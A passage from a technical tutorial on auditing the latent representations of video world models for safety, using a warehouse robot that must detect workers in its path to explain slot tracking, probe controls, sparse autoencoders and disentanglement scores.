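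Brady and colleagues match slots to objects by content, because masks don't show what a slot contains. They measure how much of the variance in each object's true properties a slot can predict, then take the slot's result for its matched object and subtract its best result for any other object. A slot matched to the worker that predicts 90% of the variance for the worker and 30% for the forklift scores 0.60.

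### A slot that changes object

The match may also fail over time. Suppose the worker steps behind a rack for two seconds and slot 3 switches to a second forklift. When the worker comes out, slot 2 represents the worker, and the pallet goes to whichever slot is free. If the auditor matches slots to objects separately in each frame, every frame may score well and the auditor will miss the change. The auditor has to record which slot matches which object before the worker disappears, then check whether those matches still hold when the worker returns.

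Paudel and colleagues trace the problem to step 4 of Slot Attention. Dividing by the sum of the shares gives every slot a full-strength update, even if it received little of the image. If the hidden worker's slot gets only 1% of each of ten patches, the division raises each weight to 10%, and the slot comes to represent whatever is now at the worker's last position.

The iSEE model compares the attention a slot receives with the most it received earlier in the video. When attention drops far enough below that peak, the model stops updating the slot's record of appearance until the object seems to be back. A separate part of the slot stores position, and a small network keeps updating it while the object is out of sight. That network learns only from where objects reappear, without labels.

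One study counted how often an object returned to the same slot after being hidden, both in rendered scenes and in KITTI, a set of real driving videos. It included RAM, a tracker trained with labelled boxes and identities, for comparison.

| Return to the same slot or track (%) | SlotContrast | iSEE | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera, hidden up to 1 second | 63.4 | 95.1 | 90.2 |
| Fixed camera, hidden over 4.2 seconds | 23.9 | 77.5 | 88.7 |
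| Moving camera, hidden over 4.2 seconds | 13.7 | 64.2 | 69.5 |
| KITTI, cars hidden up to 2.2 seconds | 29.0 | 48.4 | 87.1 |

The warehouse robot is closest to the last two rows, since its camera moves and its scenes are real. Even with iSEE, more than half of the cars in KITTI reappeared in a different slot. The remaining failures include slots that switch to a similar-looking object during the occlusion. A controller that reacts to a person in any slot could tolerate such a swap once the worker is visible again. But while the worker is hidden, it needs a slot that still describes a person in roughly the right place.

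### Hazards that are not objects

"A person is in the robot's path" is a relation between a person and a strip of floor, so it may not be in any slot, even if every object has a perfect slot. The auditor can read the person's position from their slot and calculate whether it lies inside the strip. Errors in the position carry over to the relation. If the position may be off by 30 centimetres, the auditor has to widen the strip by 30 centimetres on each side to avoid missing someone in the path.

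Wetness is a property of the floor's surface. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) describes a robot-arm scene in which Slot Attention sorted 196 patches into seven slots, with 122 of them, mostly the table, in a single slot. A warehouse floor would probably fill a similar slot. If a puddle covered 2 of 122 equally weighted patches, it would contribute less than 2% to the average in step 4, and the slot could easily fail to represent it.

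*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* finds the evidence for slots strongest in tasks such as handling separate objects, and warns that slots may fail with fluids, deformable objects and clutter. Smoke and steam, for example, are visible but have no stable outline. An ordinary camera doesn't show temperature or colourless gas, so an overheating motor could have a good slot that lacks its temperature, and a colourless gas leak would have no slot at all. The robot's makers would need to add a thermal camera or a gas detector before an auditor could look for either in the latents.

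## Training a probe for a concept and judging what it shows

If the sensors can detect a concept and the labels follow a written rule, an auditor can train a probe to test whether the latents encode the concept. Training the probe is easy, but its score is hard to interpret, because a probe can score well when the model contributes little and badly even when the latents contain the information.

Suppose the 200 occupied frames from the warehouse come from 20 encounters with people, ten frames each, and the auditor adds 2,000 frames of clear aisles.

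### From a frozen model to a first score

The auditor freezes the model before training the probe, so that training changes only the probe. If the encoder could change too, it might learn to represent people during the audit, and the score would apply to a model that no robot uses. The result holds only for the version of the model that was frozen.

The next choice is which layer to probe. The encoder in the large version of V-JEPA 2 has 24 layers, and a probe may find information in one that it cannot find in another. The safest course is to probe them all, as Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) did in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*. But the latent dynamics predicts the vectors of only one layer, normally the encoder's output. A probe on layer 10 can show what the encoder computes, but a controller cannot apply it to a rollout, because the rollout contains only vectors for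 the predicted layer.

The auditor also has to decide how to combine the patches. V-JEPA 2 gives the warehouse frame 256 patches with 1,408 numbers each, and mean pooling averages them into a single vector of 1,408. This keeps the probe small but can make distant people hard to detect. A worker close to the robot might fill 30 patches and contribute 12% of the average, while one at the end of the aisle fills two and contributes less than 1%. An attentive probe learns how much weight to give each patch, so it can focus on the two showing the distant worker, but it has more parameters to fit. Joseph and colleagues used both kinds of probe.

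The auditor should then split the data by episode, keeping all ten frames of an encounter in the same group. If the auditor instead assigned 80% of individual frames to training at random, practically every occupied test frame would have a near-copy in the training set, and the probe could pass by recognizing a particular person in a particular spot. The auditor needs three groups, one each for training, choosing settings and the final test. Joseph and colleagues tried 20 training settings on each of 24 layers, which makes 480 probes, and the best score among 480 probes on a small test set is probably partly luck.

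The first probe should be linear. It computes w·z + b, a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant, and returns "occupied" if the result is positive. Even this simple probe has 1,409 parameters after mean pooling, enough to fit almost any random labelling of 2,200 frames without error, so its score on the training frames is no evidence that the latents encode the concept.

The result of a linear probe also depends on how the auditor expresses the label. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) probed networks trained on the board game Othello. They labelled each piece "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, because linear probes can read the board in that form rather than as black and white. Similarly, a linear probe might find a worker's position relative to the robot but not on the floor plan.

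After the linear probe, the auditor trains a small nonlinear one, such as a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, the size Brodjian and colleagues used. If the nonlinear probe does much better than the linear one, the latents contain the information in a form that needs further computation, and the auditor has to ask whether the model ever does that computation.

### Why a strong probe can mislead

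Suppose one latent holds u, a worker's sideways distance in metres from the robot's centre line, negative on the left and positive on the right. The path is occupied when |u| is less than 0.8. A linear probe on u has a single threshold, so it cannot exclude workers on both sides. A nonlinear probe can do this with two hidden units, max(u, 0) and max(−u, 0), because their sum is |u|. The nonlinear probe would score perfectly even if nothing in the model combined the worker's position with the limits of the path.

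A probe as large as a modern person detector could find people in latents that were just a copy of the frame. This is acceptable for a safety monitor, because the stand-in g only has to return the right answer, but it is a problem for anyone using the score as evidence of what the model represents.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In their experiments on language models, they assigned each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

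In a warehouse version, one could toss a coin for each of 60 rack bays and label every frame with the result for the nearest bay. Suppose a probe is 95% accurate at predicting whether a person is present, on equal numbers of frames with and without people, and 93% accurate at predicting the coin tosses. The probe can evidently memorize an arbitrary label for each bay. If people mostly appear at certain bays, it may have memorized those bays instead of detecting people. A smaller probe that scored 92% on people and 55% on the coin tosses would be better evidence about the model.

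Three other controls are cheap:

- Train the probe on shuffled labels. If it still does better than chance on the test set, the split has leaked information.
- Train the same probe on raw pixels. If it does equally well, the encoder has not made the concept any easier to read.
- Train it on an untrained copy of the encoder. Whatever it can read there owes nothing to what the model learned.

A low score also needs a control, because the observations may never have contained the information. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They first trained a separate network to estimate each quantity directly from the sensor readings. The network explained 78% of the variance in stiffness, so the readings contained plenty of information about it.

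They then trained world models on the same readings and probed their latents. When a model received touch readings only as an input, the linear probe did no better than guessing the average stiffness. When the model also had to predict future touch readings, the probe explained 50% of the variance. Similarly, giving the world model a thermal camera may not put the overheating motor's temperature into the latents unless the model is also trained to predict the camera's readings.

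Conversely, a weak linear readout doesn't prove that the information is missing. A linear probe explained only 12% of the variance in drag in situations where the separate network explained 41%, yet the model's forecasts of how far an object would glide depended on drag almost exactly as they should.

### Testing on shifted data

The last step is to run the probe, with its threshold fixed, on data that the auditor has deliberately made different from the training set. The most useful changes make a shortcut that the probe might be using unreliable. For example, workers can leave off their high-visibility vests, and an engineer can switch on the aisle lights when nobody is there. Footage from a second warehouse adds differences that the auditor didn't plan.

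Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for the direction of a moving ball on one half of the picture and tested it on the other. The probe failed in the early layers but succeeded from about a third of the way through the encoder, so by that depth the encoding of direction no longer depended on where the ball was.

When the picture gets darker or noisier, the test has to score the probe's answers as well as check how much the latents change. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared four public video encoders on degraded and ambiguous input and found that features can be stable without being usable. For example, latents that ignored a person in the distance would be very stable when fog hid that person, but a probe couldn't use them to detect the person.

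### How two video models encode motion

Joseph and colleagues wanted to know whether video models store each physical quantity in one compact variable, as a physics engine does. They studied three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2, an encoder that learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches.

The first experiment used pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible. In the impossible one, an object might vanish, change shape or suddenly reverse its course. The two videos diverge at a single frame, so colour and texture barely help tell them apart. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy stayed near chance (50%) through the early layers. It then rose to between 85% and 95% at about one third of the depth, peaked in the middle layers and fell toward the output. Accuracy rose similarly in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in the smaller versions.

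The same jump appeared when the task was to distinguish shuffled videos from ordinary ones. It did not appear for counting objects, recognizing still images or classifying everyday actions, tasks that a model can often do from single frames. The jump therefore seems to come from combining information over time.

The decline toward the output is awkward for an auditor because the latent dynamics normally predicts the output layer. Joseph and colleagues also trained a new predictor on each layer of V-JEPA 2 Large, and the predictors on the middle layers detected impossible events best. A robot's makers could therefore consider building the latent dynamics on a middle layer.

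The second experiment used 392 short videos of one ball rolling in a straight line, with eight directions and seven speeds. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network. In videos with several objects, the pattern across layers was similar, but the probes were much less accurate. The best ones explained only about a third of the variance in an object's velocity.

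Direction and plausibility become readable at the same depth, but at layer 8 their probes read subspaces that overlap no more than chance would produce. The team compared these subspaces to test whether the model uses direction to judge if a motion is possible. They measured the fraction of the plausibility subspace that lies inside the direction subspace. For random subspaces, the expected fraction is k/d, where k is the number of dimensions in the direction subspace and d is the number in the whole latent vector. With k at 136 and d at 1,024, the expected overlap was 13.3%, and the measured overlap was 12.9%. The two subspaces are nearly orthogonal, as are most random subspaces of this size.

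The model's representation of direction and its accuracy on impossible videos depend on the same computation. In the layers where both emerge, some attention heads (the parts that move information between patches) focus on nearby patches and moments. Blocking this local attention reduced the variance in direction that a probe could explain from 97% to 14%, and accuracy on impossible videos from 78% to 62%. Recognition of still images hardly changed.

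The team counted the dimensions that encode direction by training a probe, removing the dimensions it used, and training another on the rest, repeating this until direction was no longer readable. They had to remove about 40 to 50 dimensions at that depth and up to 80 near the output. For plausibility, they had to remove about 20.

Steering, or changing the latents to encode a different value, also took dozens of dimensions. The team tried to turn every ball's direction toward a single target angle and checked the result with a separate probe trained on other videos. Before steering, that probe's readings were 83° from the target on average. Adjusting the latents along one to five probes left an error of more than 50°, while using 20 probes, or 40 dimensions, reduced it to 12°. The change in the separate probe's readings doesn't show that the model's predictions changed.

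The count of 40 to 50 dimensions partly reflects the method. Each round removes the dimensions that one probe happened to use, leaving others that also vary with direction. Two well-chosen dimensions, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, contain all the covariance that a linear probe can use. Removing just those two would reduce the probe to predicting the average. The count therefore measures how redundantly the latents encode direction, not the smallest number of dimensions that could encode it.

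These encoders do not have one variable per quantity. A probe can still read a quantity by drawing on the whole vector, but an auditor cannot identify a single latent for a worker's heading, or change it without affecting anything else. The auditor also cannot locate a worker by finding which patches reveal the motion, because many patches carry that information after the first third of the encoder's depth. Validating a probe for direction provides no evidence about a probe for plausibility, so each concept needs its own labels and tests.

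These results come from short clips, many showing a single rolling ball, and from encoders that learn by filling in hidden patches. Video generators may be organized differently, and the study did not test how either kind of model represents people.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for structure first and leaves the naming until afterwards. It is a second network that rebuilds a model's activation vector x from a long list of features:

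x ≈ b + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, uᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and αᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. At any moment, αᵢ is zero for most features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the vector and keeps the number of active features small. The method assumes that a network packs more quantities into its vectors than they have coordinates, so single coordinates mix several meanings. In the warehouse, it might find one feature for things that move and another for things that stay still, which would reveal a mismatch with "person" that a good probe score could hide.

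Naming the features is the weak point. Swann and colleagues (2026) applied the method to robot control policies, networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They concluded that most features were memorized, meaning they responded to a few particular episodes or scenes, and that at most one in ten was general. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, dispute this conclusion, noting that the earlier study's autoencoder read an average over all parts of a frame and that a person named each feature by looking at the episodes where it was active.

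Ahmed and colleagues instead read each part separately and fixed a list of concepts in advance. A feature kept its name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active, on starting positions and a task not used in the naming. Many features of OpenVLA, one of the policies, passed. Individual neurons, random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained copy of the policy produced no valid names. The result makes a good case for testing names on new episodes. But a feature can pass while responding to only some instances of its concept, and a "person" feature that missed half of all people would be useless for the binding premise.

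Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, applied sparse autoencoders to world-action models, which predict the future as well as choosing actions. They sorted features into memorized ones, reactive ones that describe the present, and predictive ones that carry evidence about later states or actions. In the latents that represent the future, the shares varied enormously:

| Model | Memorized | Reactive | Predictive |
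|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 80.0% | 14.1% | 5.9% |
| VLA-JEPA | 59.8% | 23.3% | 16.9% |
| LingBot-VA | 5.0% | 41.8% | 53.2% |
| FastWAM | 2.0% | 90.7% | 7.3% |

LingBot-VA predicts the future before choosing an action, which may explain its high share of predictive features. A classifier trained on hand-checked examples assigned the categories. Mai and colleagues describe their evidence as associative, so the table doesn't show which features the models use. It does suggest that an auditor should expect very different kinds of features from one model to the next.

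On video, a feature can flicker between frames. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, disappear in frame 4 and return in frame 6. A robot relying on a "person" feature that flickered like this could drive on during the gap. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) trained autoencoders on two encoders, DINOv2 and VideoMAE, with 6,144 features of which only 64 could be active for each patch. On DINOv2, the features' frame-to-frame correlation was 36% lower than that of the raw latents. Adding a training term that rewards consistency between frames reversed only part of this drop. The only version more consistent than the raw latents also divided its features into a small general group and a larger detailed one, but it rebuilt the latents less accurately.

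They also ran a control that should be used more widely, comparing a normal autoencoder with a version whose feature directions stayed random. A probe for everyday actions scored 19.7% on the normal autoencoder's features and 19.6% on the other's, even though the normal one reconstructed the latents far better. Good probe accuracy on a set of features is therefore no evidence that the features are meaningful units.

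A model's designers can also build in sparsity during training. *LpWM* (2026) trains a joint-embedding world model whose latents are mostly zero. The set of active latents indicates the current regime of the dynamics, and their sizes encode the continuous state within that regime. If a person in the path changed how the scene evolved, an auditor could look for latents that become active when that happens. There might be none if people rarely affected anything in the training data.

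### Discrete codes and the attribution problem

An auditor could instead attach a language model to the latents and ask it what they contain. Liu (2026) points out in *Probing the Latent World* that such a system can answer fluently and accurately from the language model's priors even when the latents contain little information, and calls this the attribution problem. For example, the language model might report a worker in a high-visibility vest when asked about a warehouse aisle, simply because warehouses usually have such workers.

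Ahmed and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their language model only a text record of which named features were active. For OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about actions such as grasping and placing agreed with the record. But this agreement did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. The language model's notes identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a mechanical rule applied to the same record.

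Liu's remedy does not use language. A small module compares each latent vector from a frozen V-JEPA 2 with eight learned reference vectors and replaces it with a symbol, the number of the nearest one. Liu then compared how often each symbol appeared in pairs of action categories that differ in, for example, the angle of grasp. The differences in frequency were statistically significant in all three comparisons.

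The effect was small, however. The symbols carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits about the category, roughly what a detector that is right 61% to 70% of the time would provide for two equally common categories. Some of the structure in the symbols could also come from the videos themselves, because videos of different actions differ in their pixels, and an untrained encoder would pass some of those differences on. Liu argues that the structure comes entirely from V-JEPA 2's learned representations because the encoder is frozen, but freezing the encoder does not rule out this other source. Liu's baseline, which was random noise, does not rule it out either.

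An auditor who uses a language readout can test it by asking the same question after replacing the latents with those from a different scene, or with an average over many scenes. If the readout still describes a worker, the description comes from the language model.

### Single neurons

Recent work on language models has revived the simpler option of reading individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that networks are far less tangled than researchers had believed. He estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits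 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders.

The evidence on neurons is still unsettled. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

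Nobody appears to have run these tests on a learned world model. Cammarata also examined image classifiers, and Ahmed and colleagues included neurons in their comparison on robot policies, where the neurons did poorly. The closest evidence comes from V-JEPA 2, in which Joseph and colleagues found many neurons that each respond most strongly to one direction of motion, with those directions spread around the full circle. A person can describe what each of these neurons responds to, but direction is encoded across the whole population. An auditor might still need hundreds of neurons to read one quantity, even if most neurons in a world model had one main function.

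### What a good probe result supports

Suppose a linear probe for "occupied" passes its controls and scores well on both new episodes and shifted data. These results bear on the five claims as follows.

1. **The information is in the latent.** The result supports this for the kinds of scene in the test. A poor result would not refute it, since the information might be present in a form that the probe cannot read.
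2. **It can be read out simply.** The result supports this for one layer of one version of the model.
3. **It has a variable or slot of its own.** The result provides no support, because the probe may combine thousands of latents that also carry other things.
4. **Rollouts carry it forward.** The result provides no support if every test used latents from real frames. The auditor has to run the probe on predicted latents and compare its answers with what happened.
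5. **The model's predictions depend on it.** The result provides no support, however high the score.

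## Scoring how well a latent variable matches a concept

A good probe result does not show that any single latent encodes the concept (Claim 3). Researchers test this on simulated scenes, where they know every true factor, using scores that compare each latent with each factor. The scores differ in which of the usual ambiguities they tolerate, such as reordering and rescaling the latents, distorting each latent separately, or mixing them linearly. An auditor who chooses the wrong score can pass a model that mixes its factors or fail a model that represents them well.

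### Five scores

Let s₁, …, s_d be the true factors and z₁, …, z_m the latents. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), familiar from the DSReg and CausalVerse results, is the average absolute correlation under the best one-to-one pairing π:

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σᵢ |Corr(sᵢ, z_π(i))|.

Reordering the latent variables, flipping their signs or rescaling them does not change the correlation score. If the auditor correlates ranks instead of values, the score is also unaffected by any distortion that preserves the order of a variable's values, such as taking a logarithm.

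The R² of a linear probe is the share of a factor's variance that a weighted sum of all the latents explains:

R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(sᵢ − w·z − b)²] / Var(sᵢ).

Invertible linear mixing of the latent variables doesn't lower a linear probe's R², because the probe can undo the mixing. A perfect R² therefore supports Claim 2 (simple readout) but not Claim 3.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the calculation. The auditor trains a probe for every factor and records how much latent i contributes to predicting factor j. If Pᵢⱼ is factor j's share of latent i's total contribution, the disentanglement of latent i is

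Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_d Pᵢⱼ.

A latent's disentanglement score is 1 if it helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score, DCI-D, is an average over latents that gives more weight to those that contribute more to the predictions. Completeness is calculated the same way for each factor, and is 1 if only one latent helps to predict that factor. Informativeness measures how well the probes predict the factors. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if a model has as many latents as factors and all three scores are perfect, the latents match the factors up to order and sign for a linear probe, and up to order and a separate distortion of each factor for suitable nonlinear probes.

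The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, uses mutual information I, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. For each factor, it subtracts the second most informative latent from the most informative one and divides by the factor's entropy H:

MIG = (1/d) Σᵢ [I(z_first; sᵢ) − I(z_second; sᵢ)] / H(sᵢ).

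Invertible distortions of a latent leave its mutual information with a factor unchanged, so in principle neither these distortions nor reordering the latents changes MIG. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) points out that MIG tests whether a single latent holds each factor, but not whether that latent also holds other factors.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces T-MEX, short for test-based measurement exclusivity. The auditor first lists which factors each latent should depend on. For each pair of latent and factor, a statistical test then checks whether the latent still depends on that factor once all the other factors are known. T-MEX is the number of tests whose result disagrees with the list, so 0 is best. It doesn't penalize any distortion applied to each factor separately, or any mixing of factors that the list allows.

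### One mixture, scored five ways

Suppose a model's two latents are z₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and z₂ = s₁ + 2s₂, where both factors are Gaussian with variance 1 and have correlation ρ. The covariance of z₁ with s₁ is 2 + ρ, and the variance of z₁ is 5 + 4ρ. Their correlation is therefore

(2 + ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ).

By symmetry, z₂ has the same correlation with s₂. The opposite pairing gives lower correlations, so this correlation is the MCC. It equals 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9, even though the mixing is the same.

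A linear probe recovers s₁ exactly as (2z₁ − z₂)/3, so R² is 1 for every ρ. DCI-D uses the same probe weights. Two thirds of each latent's absolute weight is on one factor and one third is on the other, so Dᵢ is about 0.08. For T-MEX, the auditor lists each latent as depending on only one factor. Two of the four test results should contradict this list, because z₁ still varies with s₂ when s₁ is known, and z₂ still varies with s₁ when s₂ is known.

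| Score | Mixture, ρ = 0 | Mixture, ρ = 0.9 | Unmixed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1 |
| R² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DCI-D | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| MIG, before dividing by entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | Depends on ρ and on how finely the auditor divides the values |
| T-MEX, with ample data | 2 | 2 | Near 0 |

To see what an MCC of 0.99 means in practice, let s₁ be the worker's reach into the path and s₂ the brightness of the aisle. As before, the path is occupied when the reach exceeds 3.54. Suppose an auditor mistakes z₁ for the reach, rescales it to variance 1 and keeps the same threshold. The alarm then sounds in one frame out of 5,000, which is as often as the path is occupied. With independent factors, it misses about 63% of the occupied frames. With ρ = 0.9, it still misses about 22% of them, or 44 of the 200. A probe that combined both latents would miss none.

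### How the standard scores fail

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) lists correlation between factors as one of several conditions under which scores mislead. Of the 62 conference papers it reviews on recovering latent factors, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

They tested the scores on synthetic encoders instead of trained models. They drew true factors from a known distribution and computed the latents from them with fixed formulas, so any error came from the scoring method. Some encoders only rescaled or distorted each factor. Others mixed the factors, dropped some, stored several copies, or spread one factor over several latents. One produced random numbers unrelated to the factors. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples.

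MCC reached 0.97 for encoders that mixed correlated factors. In a formula like the one above, it approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1. DCI-D instead fell almost to zero for even moderate mixing, so it scored a mixture that a linear probe could undo almost as low as a useless latent. Even for a perfect encoder, MIG fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 with a correlation of 0.99, because the second-best latent also carries information about a correlated factor. *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes* (2021) proposes a version of MIG with a different divisor to account for this.

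Factors can also determine one another completely. Joshi and colleagues use the example of an electrical circuit with a resistor, described by its temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Resistance depends on temperature, R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a constant of the material. Ohm's law gives the voltage, V = IR. T and I therefore determine R and V, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A model that stores only T and I loses no information, but a latent for V still represents a real quantity, even though it is redundant.

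In the warehouse, the distance to a worker, the closing speed and the time to contact are related in the same way, since any two determine the third. A model that stores distance and speed has the information needed to compute the time to contact. But no single latent represents that time, so someone has to write distance divided by speed into the stand-in g.

R² and DCI-D do not always handle such redundancy correctly. When an encoder dropped a factor that was the cube of another, both scores rightly stayed near 1. When the dropped factor depended on two others, as V does, both scores fell even though the encoder had lost no information. The auditor therefore needs to know which quantities in the requirement follow from others before interpreting a low score as lost information.

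An encoder that drops factors nothing else determines is more worrying for safety. The version of MCC used by Joshi and colleagues scores only the pairs it can match, so it can stay at 1 with only one factor left. They also prove that DCI-D approaches 1 with ample data if the remaining factors are cleanly separated, and they report a perfect score with nine of ten factors lost. No latent contributes to predicting a lost factor, so that factor drops out of the weighted average. However, one of their plots shows DCI-D falling as factors disappear. The difference may come from how the software scales the contributions, since the version in *DCI-ES* makes them add up to 1 for every factor, including a lost one. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by always reporting informativeness or R² for each factor separately, alongside DCI-D.

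Extra latents cause other errors. A model might encode a worker's heading as its sine and cosine, which together determine it exactly. MCC matches each factor to only one latent, so it scored such encoders at about 0.85 with two latents per factor and 0.65 with ten. DCI-D scores can be too high for bad encoders. For a linear mixture, DCI-D rose from 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latents as factors to 0.80 with ten times as many. V-JEPA 2 has far more latents than any list of factors an auditor could write, so neither score is reliable on its own for that model.

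Finally, MCC can be high for pure noise. With enough latents to choose from, one of them will match each factor by luck. The random encoder scored about 0.83 when it had half as many latents as there were samples. Joshi and colleagues show that the expected noise score grows roughly as

√(2 ln m / n),

where n is the number of samples, and they advise distrusting MCC when m/n exceeds 0.1.

That ratio is only a rough guide. For the 0.83 case, the formula gives 0.48, which corresponds to 10 latents and 20 samples, a ratio of 0.5. The warehouse audit has a higher ratio of 0.64 (1,408 pooled latents to 2,200 labelled frames), but the formula gives only 0.08. However, the frames are not independent. If they came from only 40 separate scenes, the effective n would be closer to 40 and the noise score would be about 0.60.

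Computing every score on a random encoder with the same numbers of latents, factors and samples is safer, and the paper also recommends it. For video, the random latents should also change as slowly within a scene as the real ones.

None of the scores passed all the tests. R² was the most robust, since neither correlated factors nor noise distorted it. The tests left out discrete factors, so they do not directly show how the scores behave on a hazard that is either present or absent.

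### The latent as a measurement

Yao and colleagues suggest treating a latent as a measurement of a real variable, like a thermometer reading. The reading may use an unfamiliar scale, but only the temperature should affect it. They say a latent exclusively measures a variable if it depends on that variable alone. Several latents, or a deliberate mixture, can also be good enough, depending on the calculation that will use them.

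This view explains why a high R² can mislead when real variables influence one another. If people trigger the aisle lights, a latent that encodes only a person's position will also predict the lighting well, and this isn't a flaw in the latent. To test whether the latent also encodes lighting, an auditor can check whether it still varies with the lighting among frames where the person's position is the same.

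In a simulation, Yao and colleagues compared three versions of a latent meant to measure a variable Z₁, which influenced two others, Z₂ and Z₃. They trained version A fully and version B for only 51 steps. Version C was version A plus 0.2 times Z₂ minus 0.1 times Z₃. The R² columns show how much of each variable's variance the latent explained by itself.

| Version | T-MEX | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
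|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C, contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Version C looks less entangled with Z₂ and Z₃ than version A when judged by R², even though the team deliberately mixed those variables into C. T-MEX ranked the versions correctly, and it also tracked the error when the team used each latent to estimate the effect of one further variable on another.

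They then used videos of ants, some exposed to a pathogen, to estimate whether exposure changed how much the ants groomed each other. They trained 2,400 classifiers to recognize grooming in the frames and considered those with over 80% accuracy. They tested whether each classifier's predictions still depended on exposure after accounting for the true behaviour. Classifiers whose predictions did gave more biased estimates on average (p = 0.0047), so two classifiers with acceptable accuracy could lead to different scientific conclusions.

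An auditor can run the same test on the probe for "occupied". The probe's output should not depend on whether the lights are on, either among frames where the path is clear or among frames where it is occupied. The test needs labels for lighting as well as for people, but no staged intervention.

With few samples, T-MEX often misses a real dependence, so a low score from 20 encounters is weak evidence. With a very large sample, it counts a negligible dependence as much as a serious one, so the auditor should also report how much the output changes. Like the other scores, T-MEX failed some of the tests that Joshi and colleagues ran, including those with dropped factors and extra latents.

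### Why averages hide a rare hazard

Most of these scores average over factors, frames or both, and either kind of average can hide a failure on the one concept that a safety requirement depends on. If a model recovers nine factors perfectly but doesn't recover a tenth, "occupied", at all, its MCC is still 0.90. Averaging over frames is worse because the path is occupied in only 0.02% of them, so a detector that always returns "clear" is right in 99.98% of frames.

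Reporting the correlation for "occupied" alone does not solve the problem. Compare two detectors on the warehouse's million frames, 200 of them occupied:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied frames missed | 10 of 200 (5%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| False alarms in clear frames | 9,998 of 999,800 (1%) | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| Correlation with the true label | 0.13 | 0.71 |

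Detector B has higher accuracy and a much higher correlation than detector A, but it misses ten times as many people. Detector A's false alarms reduce its scores because clear frames outnumber occupied ones by 5,000 to 1. The binding premise of a safety proof can hold despite false alarms but not misses, so detector A is much better by that standard.

MIG is also hard to estimate for rare events. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) estimates it from 10,000 points, sorting the values of each latent into 20 bins. A random sample of 10,000 warehouse frames would contain about two occupied ones, far too few to tell which latent carries the concept.

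The auditor should report two rates for the hazard, at the threshold the robot will use. The miss rate is the share of occupied frames in which g returns 0, and the false alarm rate is the share of clear frames in which it returns 1. Adding more clear frames of the same kind changes neither rate. The auditor should also count missed encounters, because ten missed frames could mean a brief delay in each of ten encounters or one person the robot never detected. With only 20 encounters, even an observed miss rate of zero leaves a lot of uncertainty about the true rate.

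### Scores made for human concepts

The scores so far compare latents with the factors the experimenter chose to record. Another line of research starts from human concepts. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from an image, then uses those predictions to choose a label. A robot's makers could build one that predicts "path occupied" and "forklift ahead" and uses both to decide whether to stop.

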